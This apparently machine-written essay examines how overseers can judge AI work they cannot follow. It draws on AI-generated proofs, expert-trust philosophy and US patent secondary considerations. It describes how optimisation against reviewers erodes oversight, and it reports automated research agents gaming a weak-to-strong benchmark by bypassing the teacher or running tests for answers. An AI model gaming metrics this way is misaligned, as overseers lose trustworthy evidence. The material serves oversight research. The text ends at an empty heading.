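# Judging AI Work That Experts Cannot Check: The Uses and Limits of Indirect Evidence

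## When the overseer cannot follow the work

AI systems now produce mathematics, software and scientific research faster than specialists can read it, and some of it is hard for them to follow even when they have time. The overseer, the person who must decide whether to accept the work, can judge it in two ways. Direct assessment means examining the work's content and reasoning, as a referee does with a manuscript. Indirect evidence consists of facts about the work, its effects, its reception or its maker that bear on its quality without requiring anyone to follow the reasoning. Examples include a prediction that came true and a good record on earlier problems. Each kind of indirect evidence is called an indicator. People relied on such evidence long before AI. Patients choose surgeons this way, and patent courts weigh what American lawyers call secondary considerations, such as an invention's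 commercial success.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI sent five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, an AI-generated proof that they had neither expected nor requested. It was a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that the theory of the particles carrying the strong nuclear force describes a well-defined mathematical object. The written proof ran to 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

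*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a series of public statements, describes how the group handled the material OpenAI sent them. On 3 November they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean version matched the standard ones, and whether the Lean version agreed with the written one. By 25 November they had finished assessing the first submission. Amid controversy over their holding material back, they also released everything else OpenAI had sent them, marking each item as unassessed. After at least three weeks, some of the best-qualified readers in the world had reached a verdict on only part of what the AI had written.

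### Four questions about one result

An overseer in the committee's position may want to know whether a result is correct, whether it is new, whether it matters, and whether it is safe to act on. An indicator may let the overseer answer only one of these questions.

Judging correctness alone meant establishing both that the Lean proof was valid and that the theorem it proved was the one announced. A computer can settle only the first, and Douglas and colleagues regard the second as the hard question for a problem like this one. The formal statement that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that the material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. That bears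 on novelty, which machine checking cannot assess because a valid proof passes whether its argument is original or borrowed.

People can agree that a result is correct and still not know whether it matters. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. The proof as first released would fill some 60,000 pages if written out, and Alpöge published no explanatory paper with it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. Their definition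 of proof is contestable, and the theorem holds either way, but they are right that a certificate of correctness does not show what mathematicians can learn from the argument.

A more practical version of the same gap appeared in an experiment on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built AI agents to look for ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for humans who must one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the results on a scale where 0 means that the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 means that it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five further days.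 The agents' best method also did well on new mathematics problems (0.94) and moderately on coding (0.47). Anthropic then tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no statistically significant improvement. That trial tested a single idea with a simple scoring method, so its limits may explain the failure better than any weakness in the agents' work. Still, the 0.97 was a real result on the models used in the experiment but a poor guide to whether the method would be useful elsewhere.

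Safety is a further difficulty, because the best test of a result is often to use it, and that can be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a researcher's note for the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a new drug in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not hold in a patient, and the more informative test of giving the drug to a patient could be fatal. An AI that trades shares can start with a virtual wallet and move on to a real one, so its owner learns something at each step while keeping losses tolerable. Nobody can deploy a dangerously misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and correct the mistake. The overseer of alignment research therefore has to rely on questions like "does this look good to experts?", and the researcher doubts that it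 would be wise to optimise for a yes.

How good the evidence must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An overseer might sensibly try out a program that has a one in five chance of failing, but refuse to take an irreversible step based on a safety argument that is equally likely to be wrong.

### Judging the output and judging the process

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate. She can read it and try to understand its claims, or she can look into the reputations of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls the first approach output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation.

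Most real judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a police investigator believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. The detail is evidence only because of what the investigator knows about Bob. If Bob were superintelligent, he could invent an equally good story, and the same alibi would be worth little. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch every innocent mistake but miss bugs that an employee has hidden on purpose, so the review is enough only if the manager also has reason to think the employee is hiding nothing.

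Such grounds are usually easy to find for human colleagues. Carlsmith points out that they may be harder to find for an AI system, in which case direct review of its work has to be better to compensate. Someone who can review a colleague's paper may therefore be unable to review an AI's paper of the same difficulty.

The distinction between output and process is separate from the one between direct assessment and indirect evidence. For example, running an AI-written program on a thousand inputs tests the output, but it provides indirect evidence because the person running it need not understand the code.

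Researchers have also tried to extend what an overseer can assess through scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at a task. Carlsmith's examples include splitting an evaluation into small pieces, having AIs debate a question before a human judge, and training AIs to imitate human verdicts so that they can produce many more of them. He considers it an open question how far these methods can extend oversight. Even with divided work and AI debate, a giant team of average crowdworkers would probably fail to evaluate new research in string theory, and human string theorists might do just as badly with superhuman string theory. Work at the level of the best human experts seems to him substantially easier to evaluate.

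### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Much depends on the kind of task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction taken from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

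People can be reliable judges on a fuzzy task, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even when they cannot state the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Physicists were able to correct the mistake because they can test their hypotheses. Iteration has corrected errors less well in psychology, where testing is harder.

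A crisp task can contain fuzzy ones. When one AI system searches another for bad behaviour, a person or an AI has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript, even though the job looks well defined. The Yang–Mills committee likewise needed expert judgement to decide whether the Lean code's definitions captured what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, although checking the code was crisp. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked its weak-teacher problem because the problem has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

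### How a novice can choose between experts

A layperson who hears two experts contradict each other faces a very similar problem, and much of the philosophical literature on it starts from *Experts* (Goldman 2001). Goldman's novice has no opinions in the experts' field, or none that she trusts, and will not become an expert before she has to decide. John Hardwig had earlier described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind, which Goldman thinks is too pessimistic. The novice may lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion but still have her own reasons to believe that they are good, much as a juror who did not see a crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has decent eyesight. Goldman considers five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

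The content of the experts' arguments is of limited use to the novice. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell whether they are true, and she is also badly placed to judge how well they support the conclusion. But she can watch how the exchange goes. If one expert has a reply to every point and the other repeatedly has none, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman uses the term "indirect argumentative justification" for inferring expertise from performance in this way, and then probable truth from expertise. He is cautious about it because coached witnesses and skilled debaters also look well informed.

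Counting how many other experts agree is easier, but the count is misleading when they do not form their opinions independently. If a thousand followers believe whatever a guru says, their agreement adds no evidence to the guru's own opinion. Near-unanimity among experts who are at least partly independent does count as evidence, but experts more often split unevenly, and the novice would then need to know how reliable and how independent the experts on each side are.

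Third-party appraisals include degrees, accreditations and ratings, which a layperson can look up. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, since authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the propositions that the authorities consider fundamental. An entire field can therefore be mistaken and still grant credentials in good faith. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health profession, whose members had plenty of credentials but, in Dawes's view, doubtful expertise.

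Experts' interests are often the most accessible evidence about whom to trust. Goldman reports a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Interests help little in choosing between two experts when both have something to gain. They help even less when a whole discipline shares a bias, such as a habit of overselling findings to funders, because outsiders will have trouble detecting it.

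Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about which experts to trust. Even someone who knows nothing of a field can check some of an expert's past answers, he argues, because a statement that only specialists can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Similarly, a car owner who could not have named the fault can see that the car now runs. Many such questions have a vast number of possible answers, so repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Once a novice has verified a few experts, she also has some reason to trust the people they train or vouch for. But novices cannot always look up track records; a juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to find out how often each expert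 witness has been right.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these criteria are sensible but denies that novices can use them to resolve real uncertainty, because applying them properly requires the expertise that novices lack. His best example is independence. Scientists constantly depend on one another for data, methods and background theory, and how much deference is healthy varies by subfield, so an outsider cannot tell a sound consensus from groupthink. He is harsher than Goldman on debate, and expects the well-prepared speaker to beat the genuine expert every time unless the expert is also a skilled debater. He concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, which helps only those who already trusted reliable sources.

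The objection is strong against arguments and agreement. It has less force against a record like the eclipse forecaster's, which anyone can check, although judging whether past successes resemble the current question may still require knowledge of the field. The overseer of an AI system has an advantage over Goldman's juror because she can test the system on thousands of questions with known answers before she relies on it.

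### How much an indicator is worth

Goldman measures the value of an expert's opinion with a quotient that applies to any indicator. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the indicator if the work is good, divided by the probability of seeing it if the work is bad. The overseer multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio:

$$\text{odds afterwards} = \text{odds beforehand} \times \frac{P(\text{indicator} \mid \text{good work})}{P(\text{indicator} \mid \text{bad work})}$$

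A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, and the indicator has told her nothing.

Suppose that of every 100 results an AI system submits, 20 are good and 80 are bad, so the prior odds that a result is good are 1 to 4. A panel of reviewers approves 80% of the good results and 10% of the bad ones, which gives approval a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying the prior odds by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1 that an approved result is good. In counts, the panel approves 16 good results and 8 bad ones, so an approved result has a 67% chance of being good.

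Suppose the developer then trains the system to win the panel's approval. This is optimisation pressure, which means training or selection that rewards whatever scores well on an indicator, whether or not the work is good. The panel still approves 80% of the good work, but it now approves 60% of the bad. It therefore approves 16 good results and 48 bad ones, and the chance that an approved result is good falls to 25%, barely above the 20% that the overseer could have assumed without the panel. An overseer who tracked only the approval rate for good work would notice no change. To find the damage, she would have to give the panel work that she already knew to be bad.

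Bowkis and colleagues explain such a shift. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch but leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. Anthropic's agents showed a cruder form of this. On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a coding task, the strong model was supposed to predict whether a program was correct, but an agent ran the program against tests and took the answer from the results. Anthropic caught and disqualified both entries, but they would have looked like progress in supervision if it had checked only the scores.

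The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. If one in a thousand were right (again an invented figure), an indicator with a ratio of 8, perhaps the author's standing as a serious number theorist, would raise the chance that a given proof is right to just under 1%. A computer check of every step can overcome such low odds because so few false proofs could pass it.

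Several indicators together can provide stronger evidence than one alone, provided that each adds information. Goldman considers two experts, X and Y, who both believe a hypothesis. The likelihood ratio for their shared belief is the ratio for X's belief multiplied by a second ratio, which is the probability that Y agrees with X if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if it is false. If Y is equally likely to agree with X in either case, whether that probability is 100% or 40%, the second ratio is 1 and Y's opinion adds no evidence.

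In the example before the training, approval from a second panel with the same record and fully independent errors would multiply the odds of good work by 8 again, raising the chance from 67% to 94%. If the second panel always reached the same verdict as the first, its approval would leave the chance at 67%. AI reviewers may well be closer to this second case because, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, systems that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to share mistakes.

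## How patent courts judge inventions they cannot assess

American courts have used indirect evidence to judge inventions since the nineteenth century. When a company sues a competitor for infringing its patent, the competitor almost always replies that the patent is invalid, most often because the invention was obvious. A judge or jury must then decide how large a technical step the inventor took, although they rarely have any training in the field and the invention may be decades old. Like an AI overseer, they have to judge work they may not understand, but their question is narrower, since an invention can work well, sell well and still be obvious.

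### What the law asks

To earn a US patent, an invention must be new, useful and nonobvious. Novelty is fairly easy to check, because an invention fails the test only if a single earlier source discloses every element of it. Nonobviousness requires that a new invention also differ enough from what people already knew. The Supreme Court introduced an early version of this requirement in 1851, when it rejected a patent on doorknobs that were new only in being made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal. The Court reasoned that a skilful mechanic could have made that change without being an inventor. Congress wrote the requirement into statute in 1952. *Nonobviousness* (Karshtedt, 2021) gives the economic case for it: society gains nothing by granting a monopoly on an improvement that someone would have made anyway, and rewarding easy improvements may draw effort away from more valuable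 ones.

Under the statute, a court compares the invention with the prior art, the existing knowledge in the field, including earlier patents, publications and products. The court then decides whether the differences are such that the invention as a whole would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". This person is a legal fiction, like the reasonable person in the law of negligence. The court must judge what would have been obvious to this person on a particular date, which was the date of invention under the 1952 Act and is now generally the date of the patent application.

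*Profits as Commercial Success* (Blair-Stanek, 2008) describes a lawsuit over the antibiotic Cipro in which the court decided that a person of ordinary skill would have had a doctorate in chemistry or microbiology and several years' experience designing drugs. The court then had the difficult task of taking that person's point of view while ignoring the 21 years of progress since the invention.

### The technical inquiries and the indicators beside them

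The modern test for obviousness comes from the Supreme Court's *Graham v. John Deere Co.* (1966). A court determines what the prior art contained, how it differs from the patent's claims (the numbered statements that define what the patent covers), and the level of ordinary skill in the field. It then uses these findings to decide whether the invention was obvious. The justices added that "secondary considerations" might help show how the invention came about, and gave commercial success, long-felt but unsolved needs and the failure of others as examples.

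Later courts made use of the "etc." Blair-Stanek, in *Increased Market Power as a New Secondary Consideration in Patent Law*, counts nine secondary considerations in the case law. One of them, smooth progress through the patent office, is peculiar to patents. The other eight are these:

| Indicator | What courts infer from it |
|---|---|
| Long-felt need | The need would not have lasted so long if the solution had been obvious. |
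| Failure of others | Skilled people looked for a solution and did not find it. |
| Commercial success | If the invention had been both obvious and lucrative, someone would have sold it earlier. |
| Licensing | Companies that know the field would not pay for rights to a patent they thought invalid. |
| Professional approval | Experts, and competitors especially, are unlikely to praise an obvious advance. |
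| Copying | A rival preferred this solution to the alternatives it could devise itself. |
| Unexpected results | A person of ordinary skill would not have predicted how well the invention works. |
| Near-simultaneous invention by others | Several people reached the same solution independently, so it was probably within ordinary skill. This counts against the patent. |

These indicators overlap. Blair-Stanek describes licensing as legitimised copying, and copying as a sign of professional approval. For a university that earns money from an invention only by licensing it, licensing and commercial success are the same thing. A patent owner with evidence under five headings may therefore have far fewer than five independent pieces of evidence.

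The Supreme Court gave two reasons for using the indicators. The first is that they concern economics and motives, which judges can handle better than highly technical facts. The Court cited former Justice Felix Frankfurter on how badly equipped judges are for the technological duties that patent law gives them. This reason is weaker at the patent office, which employs thousands of scientists and engineers as examiners.

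The second reason is hindsight. Once people have seen a solution, they tend to find it natural and to read it back into earlier documents that barely hint at it. A record of engineers struggling with the problem for years helps correct for this because they did not yet know the answer. High sales after the launch are less helpful because they provide little direct evidence of how hard the problem looked beforehand.

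In the same judgment, the indicators were not enough to save a patent. Cook Chemical, an insecticide maker, owned a patent on a pump sprayer with a cap that kept the bottle from leaking during shipping. The company could cite a long-standing industry problem, its supplier Calmar's failed attempts to solve it, and the sprayer's wide use. Two lower courts upheld the patent. The inventor had obtained it only by narrowing his claims to a particular kind of seal and a small gap below the cap, and the Supreme Court overturned it because a 1953 patent on containers with pouring spouts already showed both. Cook Chemical had switched to the 1953 seal in its own sprayers.

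The justices could understand how a bottle cap works, and they trusted their own reading of the prior art over the indicators. Their decision gives little guidance to a court that cannot understand the technology and must decide how far to trust the indicators.

### Four inferences from sales to nonobviousness

Commercial success is the indicator that litigants use most, and the argument from it is longer than it looks. Edmund Kitch, a legal scholar writing in 1966, broke it into four inferences, which Blair-Stanek quotes:

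1. The product succeeded because of the innovation.
2. People probably saw the potential for commercial success before anyone had developed the innovation.
3. Having seen it, they probably tried to develop the innovation.
4. Skilled people who tried must have failed, because the patent owner got there first.

Each step can go wrong. A product may sell because of its brand. The demand may have surprised everyone, so nobody had a reason to look for the invention, however easy it was. Competitors may have seen the opportunity but had better uses for their engineers. The fourth step is doubtful if a rival made the same invention soon afterwards, since that rival had not really failed. Evidence of near-simultaneous invention can reveal such cases.

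Suppose, purely for illustration, that each inference holds with probability 0.8, given that the ones before it hold. The probability that all four hold is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.41$$

An argument made of four fairly safe steps is thus more likely than not to fail somewhere. The 0.41 is the probability that sales support the conclusion in the way the argument requires. It is not the probability that the invention was nonobvious, because an invention can be nonobvious even if one of the steps fails. For example, the idea may have been so far from anyone's mind that no competitor ever attempted it.

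Better evidence can replace some of the inferences. If the patent owner proves that the innovation caused the success, the first probability rises to 1 and the probability of the whole chain rises to about 0.51. A competitor's records of failed attempts can replace more of them, because they can show directly that someone saw the opportunity, tried to take it and failed. This may be why Learned Hand, an influential appeal judge, considered long-felt need the most useful indicator and commercial success mainly a supplement to it.

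### Nexus

Blair-Stanek considers the first of Kitch's inferences arguably the weakest, and courts require patent owners to support it with evidence. The owner must show a nexus, meaning that the indicator is due to the claimed invention. Lavenue, Weirich and Coverstone's guide for litigants, *Secondary Considerations in Patent Validity Challenges* (2025), notes that later courts developed this requirement, which does not appear in *Graham*.

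Courts presume a nexus, or connection, between the evidence and the patented invention if the owner shows that the evidence concerns a specific product and that the product is "coextensive" with the claims, meaning that its relevant features are substantially the ones the patent covers. The other side then has to rebut the presumption by showing that something else explains the evidence, such as advertising, a low price, the seller's market power or features outside the patent. Lavenue and colleagues give the example of a medical device that sells well because of its display, which the patent does not cover. If the invention is only a small component of the product, courts do not presume a nexus and the owner must prove it.

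The link must also be to what is new in the claim. Most inventions combine old elements with new ones, and customers may be paying for the old ones. A court that skips this step could credit an inventor with the popularity of something other people invented.

Courts treat the absence of an indicator as neutral. They must weigh indicators when a patent owner offers them, but a patent can be valid without any. The main reason for treating absence as neutral is that most patents, including many valid ones, have little or no commercial value. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of nonobvious inventions and 2% of obvious ones succeed commercially. Success then has a likelihood ratio of 5, and lack of success has a ratio of 90/98, or about 0.92. For a court that starts with even odds, success raises the chance of nonobviousness to 83%, but lack of success lowers it only to 48%.

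The rule is therefore a good approximation for indicators that are rare even among good inventions, but it would be a poor one for indicators that good work usually has. If 80% of nonobvious inventions and 40% of obvious ones had won praise, a lack of praise would cut the chance that an invention was nonobvious from 50% to 25%. An overseer who borrows the rule should first ask how often good work of that kind has the indicator.

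### Slide to unlock

In Apple's lawsuit against Samsung over the iPhone's "slide to unlock" feature, judges drew opposite conclusions from the same indicators. Apple's patent covered a touchscreen device that unlocks when the user drags an image across the screen with a finger. Apple's designers wanted a phone that was easy to unlock but would not make calls by accident in someone's pocket.

Samsung relied on two pieces of prior art. The Neonode N1, an earlier phone, already unlocked with a sweep to the right but had no image to drag. A 1992 paper by Catherine Plaisant and Daniel Wallace described touchscreen switches, including a slider, for wall-mounted controllers of household equipment. Apple accepted that the two sources together contained every element of its claim. The parties disputed whether a person of ordinary skill would have thought to combine them. Samsung's expert called the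 combination routine. Apple's expert answered that someone designing a phone would not have turned to a wall controller, and pointed out that the 15 students in the paper's experiment generally ranked the slider fifth of six switches.

At a trial in 2014, a jury upheld the patent. In February 2016 three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals nationwide, reversed that result. According to the law firm McKool Smith's summary, they held that no reasonable jury could have placed the 1992 paper outside the relevant field, and they rejected all of Apple's secondary evidence. Karshtedt quotes them as calling the case for obviousness strong and the evidence of secondary considerations weak. In October the full court reinstated the jury's verdict and called the same evidence "particularly strong".

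The majority's reasons are in the Federal Circuit's *Apple Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (2016). They accepted four indicators:

- **Industry praise.** Samsung's internal documents described Apple's feature as a creative solution and as more precise than the unlocking on one of its own phones. The audience had also burst into cheers when Steve Jobs first demonstrated it.
- **Copying.** Several of the same documents recommended changing Samsung's phones to work like the iPhone.
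- **Commercial success.** In a survey, customers were less likely to buy a device without the feature and would pay less for it. Apple had also opened its first iPhone television advertisement with the gesture.
- **Long-felt need.** Apple's expert testified that phone designers had tried to prevent accidental calls and had produced only frustrating solutions. Samsung's documents recorded problems with its own alternatives, including one phone that unlocked at a slight flick.

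Samsung's internal documents are the best of this evidence, because its staff wrote them for their own use, had no reason to flatter Apple, and referred specifically to the unlocking feature. They are good evidence that the feature was better than Samsung's alternatives, but they bear only indirectly on whether it had been hard to think of.

The majority also used the same documents as evidence of praise, copying and long-felt need. If the documents justified a likelihood ratio of 3, counting them as three independent indicators, each with that ratio, would produce a ratio of 27. The judges did not calculate this way, but anyone who tallies the indicators in favour of a patent risks counting the same evidence more than once.

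The connection between the iPhone's sales and the patent is even weaker. An unlocking gesture is a small part of a phone, so Apple needed the survey and the advertisement to establish a nexus. In other cases, the Federal Circuit had accepted that advertising can undermine a nexus because it offers another explanation for sales. Here the majority treated the advertisement as evidence of a nexus, reasoning that it drew attention to the patented feature and that Apple's marketing staff must have considered the feature important.

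The dissenting judges objected more convincingly that the survey showed only that customers liked sliding to unlock, not that they cared about Apple's particular way of doing it. Since the Neonode already unlocked with a sweep, the cheers and the sales might have been for something Apple had not invented. The majority declined to consider this argument because Samsung had not made it in the appeal. The three-judge panel had reasoned similarly about another Apple patent, for automatic spelling correction. IPBiz's *Apple's "slide to unlock" and autocorrect patent claims found obvious by CAFC* (2016) reproduces the panel's reasoning that copying proves nothing if the copied feature was already in the prior art. The full court reinstated the verdict on that patent too.

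Much of the disagreement between the two rulings was about who should decide. The majority assumed that the jury had resolved every factual dispute in Apple's favour, asked whether a reasonable jury could have done so, and then drew the legal conclusion. They also required Samsung to prove obviousness by clear and convincing evidence, the usual standard when someone challenges a patent in court. Judge Dyk, who had written the panel's opinion, dissented. He objected that the majority had turned a legal question into a factual one for juries, including how much weight secondary considerations deserve. The final ruling therefore establishes only that the evidence was good enough to support the verdict. There was no known answer against which anyone could check whether the verdict was right.

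### What a licence shows

The nexus rules are looser for licences. *Ancora Technologies, Inc. v. Roku, Inc.*, which the Federal Circuit decided in June 2025, concerned a patent on a way of preventing unauthorised use of software by storing a record of the licence in the part of a computer's memory that holds its start-up program. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the patent office, had found the claims obvious in light of two earlier patents. As evidence that they were not obvious, Ancora offered a joint press release with another company, which it presented as industry praise, and licences it had sold to companies it had sued.

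The Board dismissed both the praise and the licences for lack of nexus, and the Federal Circuit agreed only about the praise. The press release concerned plans for security products, and Ancora had not connected those products to the claims in dispute. Licences do not need such a close connection, because someone who licenses a patent is paying for the patent itself. With a product, a court has to work out which features people were buying, since many of them may not be covered by the patent. The judges held that an owner need not tie a licence to specific claims, or show that the patent was the only one in the deal or the sole reason for it.

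Companies often buy licences because settling costs less than fighting, so a licence may not show that a patent is strong. The judges answered that Ancora's licensees had paid far more than a trial would have cost and knew about the relevant prior art. One had settled after four years of litigation, another within a month of trial and a third the day before trial. The Board had said it could not tell whether the payments reflected the strength of the patent or merely the size of the risk, but the judges failed to see the difference.

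A company may pay much more than the cost of litigation to license a patent it thinks is probably invalid. Suppose it believes that the patent has only a 20% chance of surviving a trial, but that it would owe $200 million if the patent did survive. Its expected loss is $40 million, so it would be sensible to settle for $30 million even if the trial itself cost only $5 million. Comparing a fee with legal costs therefore rules out a nuisance payment, but estimating the licensee's confidence in the patent also requires knowing how much was at stake. The judges refused to compare fees with potential damages because damages depend on how much the defendant used the invention, not on the patent's strength. That is a reason to adjust for potential damages, since otherwise a large fee may only mean that the defendant was a large company.

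The Federal Circuit sent the case back to the Board without declaring the patent valid. It told the Board to reconsider the licences, including others that Ancora had sold for much less than the expected cost of litigation. The cheap licences matter because an owner who can choose which deals to present will choose the most impressive.

### Sorting evidence by when it arose

Karshtedt thinks *Graham* divided the evidence in the wrong place. Some judges treat the three technical inquiries as the real test and use secondary considerations only to rebut a finding of obviousness, while others weigh all the evidence together. Courts have said little about what to do when the two kinds of evidence conflict. Karshtedt argues that the division leads courts to discount or overvalue evidence arbitrarily, depending on its category.

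He would divide the evidence by time instead. *Ex ante* evidence arose independently of the patent, generally before the inventor filed the application. *Ex post* evidence appeared in response to the invention or during its later development. The failure of others is *ex ante* evidence, as are earlier publications, because both help to show what people in the field could do without the inventor's help. Commercial success, praise, copying and licensing are normally *ex post*. Near-simultaneous invention can count as *ex ante* evidence even if the second inventor finished slightly after the filing date, as long as the work was independent.

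The distinction matters because people who respond to an invention already know the answer, and its owner can influence their response through advertising, pricing or the threat of a lawsuit. The owner could not influence failures that came before the invention. For an AI system's solution to an open problem, the corresponding evidence would be researchers' earlier failed attempts to solve that problem.

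Under Karshtedt's test, Samsung's documents in the slide-to-unlock case are all *ex post* evidence, even where the court used them to show a long-felt need. Courts judge a patent's obviousness as of its priority date, which for this patent was December 2005. The documents compared Samsung's phones with the iPhone, which Apple did not sell until 2007. The main *ex ante* evidence in Apple's favour was testimony about phone designers' earlier efforts to prevent accidental calls.

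Earlier failures show that a problem was hard, but only if the people who failed had access to the same knowledge as the person who succeeded. In the sprayer case, the Supreme Court disregarded failed attempts from before 1953 because the pouring-spout patent of that year made the solution available to anyone who looked.

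## How reliable the patent indicators have proven, and what carries over to AI

Nobody can directly measure how accurate the patent indicators are, because no independent record shows which inventions were really obvious. Scholars have instead examined the reasoning behind the indicators, run experiments on mock jurors and tallied judges' rulings. This work casts doubt on commercial success as an indicator and gives more support to the failure of others.

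### The trouble with inferring difficulty from sales

In a 1988 article, *Commercial Success and Patent Standards*, the legal scholar Robert Merges argued against using commercial success as a patent indicator. He reviewed economic models and empirical studies of how companies innovate and, according to Blair-Stanek, found that this research undermined all four of Kitch's inferences.

Kitch's chain begins with the assumption that a product sold because of the invention. Courts test this assumption through the nexus requirement, but Merges pointed out that the requirement had softened since an earlier court wanted it to be "positively clear" that the success resulted directly from the invention. The chain then assumes that competitors saw the opportunity, but companies work with incomplete information and differ in how closely they follow demand. A company that sees the opportunity may still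 not pursue it, because a new product could be unprofitable for a firm with an established one. Academic researchers may be working in another direction for reasons that have little to do with money. Finally, the chain assumes that because the patent owner came first, everyone else must have failed. Merges separates invention, the technical step itself, from innovation, which brings a working version to market, so the first company to sell a solution may not have been the first to find one.

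Merges would therefore give commercial success much less weight than the failure of others, which needs fewer of these assumptions.

Such a record persuaded a federal appeals court in 1897 to uphold a patent on an improvement to the sewing machine, even though the court admitted that the change now looked very simple. *Not So Obvious after All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) quotes the court's reasons. The manufacturers employed a great many mechanics, and none of them had found the solution in 20 years, even though for several of those years the patent owner's own machines had contained braces that would have been easy to adapt. The company later built the improvement into more than nine million machines. Those sales prove that the change was worth making, but they are much weaker evidence that it was hard to see than the 20 years in which no mechanic found it.

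The fact that nobody has done something before is weaker evidence, since perhaps nobody tried. In 1918 the same court called that fact alone persuasive, though not conclusive, and upheld another patent partly because of it. The Supreme Court reversed the decision two years later.

### How sales and licences mislead

Courts usually measure commercial success by revenue or market share, but Blair-Stanek uses an imaginary mousetrap maker to show that these measures can mislead even when the figures are accurate. Several companies sell ordinary traps in a competitive market, and all have long wanted to develop a better one for customers with serious rodent problems. One company succeeds, patents the new trap and stops making the old kind.

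| | Ordinary trap | Better trap |
|---|---|---|
| Traps sold per year | 3 million | 1 million |
| Price | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Cost per trap | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Revenue | $3.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Profit | $0.3 million | $1.1 million |

The company's profit has almost quadrupled. Its rivals knew what they were looking for, had good reason to look and did not find it. A court should therefore infer that the trap was not obvious. But a court that looks at revenue will see that the trap's sales are a third lower than those of the trap it replaced.

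The opposite error is easier to cause deliberately. A company can earn high revenue from almost any product by selling it below cost. Courts already treat advertising as a rival explanation for sales, and Blair-Stanek argues that underpricing explains them at least as well. He would have courts count profits instead of revenue. That would fix the mousetrap case and expose underpricing, but companies can manipulate their reported costs too, and a large profit still would not show whether anyone else had tried to make the product.

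Licences can also be misleading evidence, because a company may pay for one to avoid a shutdown. In another of Blair-Stanek's examples, a software company patents a process for running widget factories without realising that its customers consider the process an obvious next step. It spends $1 million on development, sells only 50 copies at $10,000 each, and loses $500,000. It can still sue the factories that wrote their own version. If it wins an injunction, a factory may have to stop production while its engineers find a way around the patent, and the factory's owner would pay up to its expected profits to avoid that. The Supreme Court made injunctions harder to obtain in 2006, but where the threat is credible, the size of the licence payment reflects the cost of a shutdown.

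A company that risks a shutdown or large damages may therefore pay far more for a licence than a trial would cost, as Ancora's licensees did.

The nexus requirement is meant to filter out such cases, but it can also exclude good evidence. Liu points out in *Fixing Secondary Considerations in Patent Obviousness Analysis* that years may pass between an application and the final patent. In that time the product changes, staff leave, and the lawyers may not hear what the engineers are doing. A company can end up with a successful product that uses its invention but no longer matches the wording of its patent.

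### Mock jurors who know the answer

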